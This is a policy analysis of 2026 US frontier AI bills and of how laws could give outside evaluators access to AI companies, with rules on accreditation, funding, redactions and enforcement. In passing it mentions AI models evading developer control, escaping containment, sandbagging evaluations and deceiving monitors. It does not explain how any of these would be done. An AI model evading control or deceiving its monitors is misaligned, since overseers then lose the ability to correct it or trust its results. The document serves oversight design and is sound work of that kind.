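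Anthropic's draft bill would require the evaluator to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found the risk in the first week of a six-week assessment would still have until 72 hours after the assessment ended to report it.

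The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Commerce would then have to ask a federal court to block the model and make its own detailed case. The court would give no special weight to the views of Commerce or the evaluator (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Unless the court acted within the two weeks, the company could presumably release the model.

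**The FRONTIER Act.** Under the July text, the verifier would have to alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours of concluding that a risk was imminent. The secretary could order the suspension of the model's release, internal use or development. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it, and the company could challenge it afterward.

If the verifier considered the risk serious but not imminent, it would recommend changes in its report. The company would have 14 days to describe what it planned to do, and the verifier another seven to say whether it considered that enough. But the company could release the model in the meantime. The penalties would cover refusing access, failing to respond and making false statements in the response, but not rejecting the verifier's advice.

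The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending." Read literally, this definition requires only the risk to be imminent, not the harm. A virus might take a year to grow and spread, but the danger that someone will use the model to make it begins on the day of release. The secretary could therefore probably act in this case, although the company's lawyers would dispute that reading.

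Under the **MONITOR Act**, the company would need government approval before releasing the model, so officials could stop the release by withholding approval. The company would then have to convince them that the evaluator was wrong. Requiring a license for release would not by itself stop the company from using the model internally.

Under the SAFE AI Act, a government evaluator would test a model before the company used it, even internally. The model would have to meet federal safety standards, and the secretary could block it if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. The company could be liable if a model it released took unintended actions against other people. For the first 18 months, though, the government would have to rely mostly on emergency orders.

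If the government does nothing, the MONITOR Act keeps the model unreleased, while Anthropic's draft, and usually the FRONTIER Act, lets the company release it. This is the most important difference between the proposals because evidence about catastrophic risks is often ambiguous, and two weeks is very little time for a small agency to prepare a court case. It matters most for open-weight models, which a company can't withdraw after a mistaken release.

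Requiring approval also has drawbacks. Officials would have to review many harmless models, and an agency with too few experts might delay them or approve everything. The requirement would also give whoever controls the agency a great deal of power over individual companies.

### The criticism of Anthropic's draft

Critics of Anthropic's draft mainly complained that anyone could become an evaluator, that the government could almost never block a model, and that the rules would be hard to strengthen later.

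Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on law and AI, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point," Hashim reports. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The draft forbids payments that depend on results, but a company could still choose the most lenient evaluator.

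Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry." He pointed out that the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but not how leaving it on the market might harm people. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

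Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, objected that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department couldn't define what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass another law whenever the rules became outdated.

Hashim thinks the draft undermines Anthropic's claim to put safety first. He also thinks it improves on the July FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its rules on companies' security and its treatment of models that escape containment or automate AI research.

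Anthropic at first defended the draft. A spokesperson told Politico that it represented the framework the company had been promoting since June and contained "sensible policies," according to Bot Mutiny. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He also suggested that future proposals would address some of the other problems.

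This response addresses preemption much more directly than the need for a court order. That requirement is hard to reconcile with Amodei's June essay, which used aviation as its model, because aviation regulators can keep a new airliner from flying without going to court. The spokesperson's description is also difficult to accept in full, since the June framework was meant to stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators and the draft apparently makes it easy for them to do so.

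Anthropic has a reason to want a judge involved. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company is more afraid that the government will use rules against it than that the government will be unable to enforce them against everyone. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch." An official who could block a model without answering to anyone could use that power to punish a company for its politics. But a court can check for this after a temporary order takes effect, which protects the company and the public better than making the government win its case first.

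### The federal testing center and the White House

The fear of political interference also applies to the government's testers. The Commerce Department's testing center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the bills' supporters and critics often still call it CAISI. It tests models under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and three other developers.

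CAISSI can't require developers to cooperate. They can legally refuse to provide a model, and the center can't fine a company or delay a release. In June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, but Obernolte and Trahan described participation as voluntary in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reported that the center would have no funding unless Congress approved it.

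Companies may find it hard to refuse government requests even when they are formally free to do so. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, by requiring approval before release, would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A company that depends on government contracts, or fears the government's displeasure, may treat such a request as an order. It would have fewer protections than under a statute, which would at least define what officials could ask for and how a company could appeal.

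CAISSI is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, so a request for its officials to report informally to a White House office raised concerns about its independence. The Associated Press revealed the request on November 8 in a story carried by PBS News. It is normal for a president's staff to want to know about a dangerous model, but an informal arrangement leaves outsiders with little way to find out whether anyone asked the testers to soften a result or to look harder at a company the president dislikes. Several of these companies and their executives are active in politics, so if CAISSI cleared one company's model and criticized another's, people could reasonably question the motive even if the tests were sound.

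This concern is greatest for the SAFE AI Act, which would give CAISSI far more power. Hashim and colleagues report that the center could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or how much the developer puts into building them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, and so in effect ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators may need to please their superiors to keep their jobs, even though they don't need to please a developer.

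Private verifiers would avoid only part of this problem, because Commerce would decide who got a license. The July FRONTIER Act also lets the secretary of commerce appoint the under secretary for AI security and issue an emergency order even if the under secretary disagrees. But the secretary would have to give the factual basis for a final order in writing and, if Commerce had published relevant testing methods, include the results from those methods. These requirements would make a politically motivated order easier to challenge but would do little about a decision not to act, which needs no written explanation.

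### What would happen to state laws

The bills changed most on preemption during 2026. In June Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft from which they later took the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). LawAI argued that Congress should not pass it as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

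*Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, explains that the June draft would have overridden state rules on AI development generally, while the July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden only those on transparency, audits and incident reports. But these three areas are most of what the main state laws cover. According to Hashim, both the July bill and Anthropic's draft would have overridden California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Illinois would have lost its audit requirement before the first audit took place.

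*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on another draft, which would have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Two days after that report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in a letter asking Senate leaders for safety standards set by the government rather than by companies, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress.

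As of December, none of the three bills from members of Congress would override stronger state laws. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, her Republican cosponsor, also wanted to let Utah and other states set their own safeguards.

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the July bill for avoiding a patchwork of state rules, the usual argument for preemption. Overlapping state and federal rules could be expensive for developers. If Massachusetts passed its bill and Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, a developer might need one evaluation every 120 days for the state and another every six months for the federal government. Congress could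 reduce the duplication without cancelling the state's rules by letting one report satisfy both laws when it meets the stricter requirements.

Preemption is easier to defend when the federal law is strong and regulators can update it. Anthropic's draft would have replaced state laws with rules that only Congress could tighten, which makes its preemption much harder to defend. Even a strong federal law depends on an administration willing to enforce it, and state attorneys general provide some protection if the administration is unwilling.

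A compromise could bring preemption back. OpenAI's endorsement in September covered the audits in the July FRONTIER Act, which still overrode state laws. Trahan has said she is still talking with Obernolte, who has long favored preemption and could ask for it in exchange for his support.

The sponsors will also have to reintroduce their bills, because bills that haven't become law expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next Congress. But Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so any of these proposals would probably need substantial Republican support. As of early December, the SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer and the other bills had none.

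## How a legal right of access could be designed and enforced

Any legislature that gives outside evaluators a right of access has to decide who gets it, who pays them, what they may see and what happens when a company refuses. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, covers most of these choices. Some of its authors work for organizations that would carry out the audits, so they stand to benefit if legislatures require audits.

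### Who may evaluate

A law could give the right of access only to organizations that an official body has accredited as competent and independent. The best argument for this is that the body can withdraw accreditation from an evaluator that leaks secrets or does careless work. Alternatively, the law could give the right to any researcher who meets published conditions. Open eligibility is better for finding problems that nobody thought to look for, such as GPT-4's safeguards failing when prompts were in languages with little training text. A third option is to give the right to government staff, who can use classified knowledge about weapons, although agencies struggle to match private salaries.

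These options can coexist because they suit different kinds of access. Accredited evaluators and officials could see internal systems, while other researchers get protected use of the public product. The EU's Digital Services Act makes a similar distinction between public and non-public data.

Brundage and colleagues propose tiers of accreditation. Everyone accredited would need a basic credential in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialists could add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work under a lead auditor, which would let academics gain experience.

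Independence is harder to define than competence. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for its members, overlooks evaluators' recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. He argues that it also lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A member of METR's team at Anthropic received a job offer from the company, which METR disclosed voluntarily. A law could make such disclosure compulsory and bar evaluators from joining a company they had recently assessed.

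A long ban on moving between companies and evaluators would exclude many of the few people who can do this work. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent company employees serve as specialists under a lead auditor with no stake in the company. Limits on the share of revenue from one client cause a similar difficulty. In other fields, an auditor is often considered too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An evaluator whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20% from each, so it would exceed either limit even if it treated them all impartially.

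### Who selects and pays the evaluators

The simplest arrangement is for each company to hire its own evaluator. This needs no new agency, and the company can pick someone who already understands its systems. Financial auditing shows the risk of having companies pay their own evaluators. The energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

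Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audits and can fine or bar auditors. But companies kept paying their auditors, so auditors still had a reason to please them. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors had approved accounts without enough evidence in 46% of the audits it reviewed. The overall rate is probably lower, because the board tends to pick riskier audits.

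Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with a board appointed by several governments so that no single one could control it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the White House Accord's independent assessments, and the article's subheading is a question about who audits the AI auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments, so it would probably gain business from stricter rules.

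A regulator could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a compulsory levy on developers. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, run by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far fewer dirty factories as clean, and the factories then polluted less. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI model, so repeat checks might catch fewer mistakes in AI audits, but the incentives are similar.

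The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one body to handle accreditation and funding. Insurers, business customers or taxpayers could also pay for audits. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a strong reason to want accurate audits. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $100 million has little reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. Public funding avoids dependence on industry, but a hostile legislature could cut it off.

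It seems best to fund evaluations through a levy and assign evaluators at random from a list of qualified ones. The company could object to a particular evaluator over a conflict of interest or a lack of skill, but the regulator would decide. Random assignment would make it harder for officials to send a harsh evaluator to a company they disliked.

Aviation shows the danger of letting a company's employees check its products on the regulator's behalf. The US regulator, the FAA, relied on Boeing's employees for much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing certified 96% of the plane's parts itself. In an internal survey, 39% of the employees doing this work perceived "undue pressure" from managers, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

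The FAA also knew too little about the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. An AI regulator that delegates testing would still need engineers who can redo some of the tests, so that it can tell good evaluations from bad ones.

### What access each question requires

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader should have in the result. (They are separate from the levels AL1 to AL3 that Charnock and colleagues proposed for the EU's Code of Practice.)

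| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off; limited internal information | Systems the company didn't disclose; gaps between written policy and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Gray-box access, safety cases, samples of training logs, incident records, staff interviews | Problems in anything the auditors didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
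| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the two highest levels infeasible in January 2026. AAL-4 is for cases where a very suspicious party must be able to trust the result, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

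The levels would stop a company from presenting a three-week test as a full audit, but a single level can mislead too. METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on interviews and internal data, as an AAL-2 audit would, yet METR had no access to the unreleased models. A law should therefore also specify what an evaluator needs for each important question:

- To find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, the evaluator needs a helpful-only version and enough time to try different methods.
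- To check whether a company followed its own release rules, the evaluator needs decision records and interviews. The weights would be almost useless here.
- To find out whether training rewarded deception, the evaluator needs copies of the model from different stages of training and the code that graded its answers.
- To rule out a secret training run, the evaluator needs complete records of computing power, preferably including some from the company that runs the data center.

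The evaluator also needs a list of every model in use. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness," where auditors correctly find that a company's best-known product is safe but miss a riskier internal model.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR had access to hundreds of transcripts before a check suggested that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. A right to see records should therefore include a right to choose the sample and to test whether the records are complete.

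If a company withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an unfavorable conclusion. Similarly, financial auditors who can't get enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. This approach costs little and doesn't require a judge, but it only works if someone, such as a regulator or a large customer, requires the company to get a clean opinion.

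### How to protect secrets

The most common objection to a right of access is that secrets will leak. A law can reduce this risk by having evaluators work at the company's offices and on its computers, so that the company controls what they copy. This is probably the best option for weights and the most sensitive documents. But the company may then be able to watch what the evaluators search for and prepare its answers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want testing environments that also keep the tests secret from the company.

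Secure computing could protect both the developer and the evaluator by running the evaluator's test next to the model inside protected hardware and releasing only the agreed results. This works better for fixed tests than for investigations, because investigators often don't know what to ask until they have read the files.

An evaluation organization could also protect confidential information the way merging companies do. Before two rivals merge, a "clean team" that makes no business decisions may examine both sides' confidential prices and contracts and share only its conclusions with everyone else. The evaluation organization could keep separate teams for Anthropic and OpenAI, with a few senior reviewers seeing both companies' information. Limits on working for rivals could then apply to individual evaluators for perhaps a year, and the organization could still compare companies.

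Evaluators could also face penalties for disclosing trade secrets without authorization. US law makes this a crime for federal employees, and a legislature could extend the rule to private evaluators. The rule would need an exception for telling the regulator about a serious danger, or a company could use it to silence evaluators.

The regulator's own files might be the biggest target. In 2016 hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and used unpublished company results to trade shares. An AI regulator should keep its most sensitive material offline, and may not need to hold model weights if it can inspect them at the company. Leaks would still be possible, as they are when only employees have the information.

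### Settling disputes over redactions

A company's formal power over a report doesn't reliably predict how it will use that power. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could veto or cut any part of METR's October review of another part of its August risk report, yet it cut nothing. About two weeks later, under terms without a veto, Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the assessment of Anthropic's research speed. The October review probably had fewer secrets to reveal, because METR had based it only on Anthropic's internal risk report.

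The company, the evaluator, or a third party could make the decision. The company knows best what would help its competitors, while the evaluator knows best which evidence the conclusions depend on. The main argument for a neutral reviewer is that neither the company nor the evaluator can weigh these considerations impartially. Brundage and colleagues favor arbitration until a standards body can take over.

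Suppose METR had written its November report under a law that worked like this:

1. METR sends the full report to Anthropic and a regulator on the same day, and the regulator keeps its copy sealed.
2. Anthropic has ten working days to mark the passages it wants removed. For each one, it must give a ground that the law allows, such as trade secrets or public safety, and explain the harm it expects.
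3. METR replies and can offer a less revealing version, such as a range instead of an exact number.
4. A neutral reviewer with independent technical advisers reads the passages and rules on each within another ten working days.
5. METR publishes the report with a description of each cut and the reason for it. Either side can appeal to a court, and a disputed passage stays sealed until the court decides.

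American courts already do something similar when someone sues a federal agency for withholding records. The agency usually has to give the court a list justifying each omission, and the judge can read the records privately.

The reviewer would consider whether publication would cause the harm, whether a vaguer version would prevent it, and how much METR's conclusion depends on the passage. The table applies these criteria to the kinds of evidence Anthropic removed.

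| Evidence removed | Best argument for removing it | Plausible ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Rivals would learn how fast Anthropic is improving its methods | Publish a range, because the pace doesn't reveal the methods |
| Key intermediate measures | They might show which stage of training is producing the gains | Publish the combined effect and keep the separate figures sealed |
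| Details of bottlenecks | A rival could avoid the same problem | Publish how likely the bottlenecks are to slow progress, but not their technical causes |
| Forecasts | They might reveal plans for future models | Publish the overall forecast without details of particular models |

Only METR, Anthropic and anyone they have told know what the passages contain, so the actual rulings might differ. But if a range for algorithmic progress were published, other researchers could check whether it fits METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The regulator could also ask a second accredited evaluator to read the sealed report and say publicly whether it agreed. A second opinion would be especially useful here because much of the evidence was ambiguous.

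A company could overwhelm the reviewer by marking every paragraph as confidential, so the law should let the reviewer charge for frivolous claims. Reviewers may also lean toward secrecy, because the company will complain loudly if they wrongly publish a trade secret, and nobody can undo the damage, while the public will probably never find out if they wrongly hide evidence. Publishing how often each reviewer sides with the company and letting the evaluator appeal would help.

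### Protecting researchers from retaliation

Researchers who have no contract with a developer mainly need protection from lawsuits and account bans. Brundage and colleagues support a safe harbor against both for good-faith researchers who follow published rules. They add that it should not leave both the developer and the auditor free of liability for harm.

A legal right of access is hard to use if the researcher has to prove why the company closed her account. American law eases this burden for employees who report fraud at listed companies. The employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her without the report. A similar rule could apply when a company bans a researcher soon after she publishes an embarrassing result. The company could still suspend her immediately if she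 was extracting instructions for a weapon, but it would have to justify the ban afterward.

Evaluators inside a company need different protection, because the company can punish them by not inviting them back. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 can't prevent the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. Rules about an evaluator's conduct can't fix this while the company decides who returns. The law could give each evaluator a fixed term, require the regulator's consent to end it early, and let the regulator choose the next evaluator.

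Evaluators may also fear lawsuits. A company whose share price falls after a critical report could sue for far more money than a small nonprofit has. It is therefore reasonable to protect evaluators from liability for honest mistakes, but this protection should not cover an evaluator who knowingly signs a false report.

### What a company must do after a bad finding

Access achieves little if a company can ignore what evaluators find. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in development decisions.

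The mildest option is to require companies to respond to evaluators' findings. Charnock and colleagues propose that each company make a senior employee responsible for the findings, publish which recommendations it will adopt, and report on its progress. Serious problems that the company doesn't fix would go to its board and, if that failed, to the government. The best argument for requiring companies to respond to recommendations, rather than follow them, is that evaluators make mistakes, as the auditors in the sandbagging experiment did.

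A stricter rule would require the company to fix the problem before releasing the model or continuing to use it. This would prevent a company from publishing a refusal and leaving the problem unfixed, but it would also give private evaluators a power that normally belongs to public officials.

US aviation combines required responses with required repairs. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, which the government must answer within 90 days but need not accept. If the Federal Aviation Administration agrees that an aircraft type has an unsafe condition, it can order owners to fix the problem by a deadline, and they can't legally fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. An AI law could likewise require a public response to every finding, but a repair only when the regulator adopts the finding. The evaluator should then test the repair, because a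 company may fix only the example in the report and leave the general weakness.

### Enforcement tools and how they fail

Fines work best when a company openly refuses access. If a company expects to gain $200 million by keeping evaluators out, a certain fine of more than $200 million should change its mind. But if it hides a bad test result and thinks there is only a 10% chance that anyone will find out, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion to deter it. Rewards for whistleblowers would help by raising the chance of discovery. A fixed maximum fine also deters companies less as they grow, so a daily fine or one set as a share of revenue is better.

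A court can order a company to hand over specific records or open a specific system, and a judge can punish defiance with further fines or even jail. The main weakness is delay, because a company can appeal until the model in question is obsolete. Vague duties add to the delay, since lawyers can argue for months about whether a company has "cooperated." A duty to let named people read a certain log by a set date leaves little to dispute.

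Suspending a model's release is the strongest tool against a company that needs the revenue. It doesn't affect a model used only inside the company unless the law covers internal use, and it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Regulators may also hesitate to use it. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, by which time China, the European Union and many other countries had acted. A regulator would find it even harder to switch off a model that hospitals and government agencies used every day. The threat of a smaller step, such as blocking a new version while customers keep the old one, would be more believable.

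Liability lets victims sue after harm occurs, even if no regulator has noticed the problem. But victims may be unable to prove which model caused the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth. A right of access would strengthen liability by preserving evidence. Courts could also presume that records a company unlawfully withheld would have supported the victim's case.

Making auditors liable for false assurance encourages them to be careful, but it can also make their work less useful. The NTIA's *independent evaluations*, part of a US government report, cites a commenter who thought the risk of liability would call for audits as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. An auditor can safely confirm that a company has a monitoring policy, but it is much riskier to judge whether the monitoring would catch a clever agent, which is far more important. Some auditors might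 refuse to examine the most dangerous systems.

Governments could also refuse to buy AI from companies that haven't had a suitable audit, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. This would be quicker than a court case, but it wouldn't affect developers that don't want government customers.

### Cost, scarce evaluators and box-ticking

The fees in the assurance table are affordable for frontier developers. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in several state laws. But the fee estimates are very uncertain and may be too low. METR's short inquiry at OpenAI used about $400,000 in free API credits, which is within the estimated range for an entire AAL-1 audit. Staff time and delayed releases could cost more than the fees, so small developers should have lighter duties.

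The shortage of evaluators is a more serious objection. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating frontier AI for safety. If ten developers each hosted three teams of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, they would need 180 evaluators, probably a large share of the field. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists skills and access to information among the assurance market's main problems. The two are connected, because people can't learn to audit internal systems they never see. A law could start with the few most capable developers and add others as more people qualify.

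Some politicians don't trust existing evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider them too close to the leading AI companies. Critics also object to their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has funded much of the work on AI risk. One lead investigator of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR said he joined after the inquiry had finished.

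Disclosure rules that covered spouses and pending appointments would help with cases like this. So would using several evaluators with different backgrounds and backers, since no single evaluator will satisfy everyone. The defense contractor Booz Allen, for example, already evaluates AI systems for clients and might reassure officials who distrust nonprofits. But it depends heavily on government contracts, so it may be reluctant to criticize a model that an agency wants to use.

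Even a trusted evaluator's assessment can become a formality. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that poorly designed assessment may protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. A team led by Cornell University researchers checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The missing audits were not necessarily illegal, because employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law covered their tools.

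*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of measuring whether AI might escape human control is too young for much of the talk about "verifying" and "auditing." There are no settled methods, and companies may have unintentionally trained their models to do well on the available tests. Cotra works at METR but was writing independently. METR has also published a proposal for better informing the public about these risks.

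This is a strong argument against safety certificates, but not against access. People who rely on a certificate have to trust a judgment that experts don't yet know how to make reliably. If the evidence is published, other experts can find the mistakes. A law could therefore require evaluators to report what they tested, what they found and how confident they are, without declaring a model safe. The regulator could also have a second team repeat some evaluations with the same access, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. If the two teams often disagreed, that would be a good reason not to base automatic penalties on one team's result.
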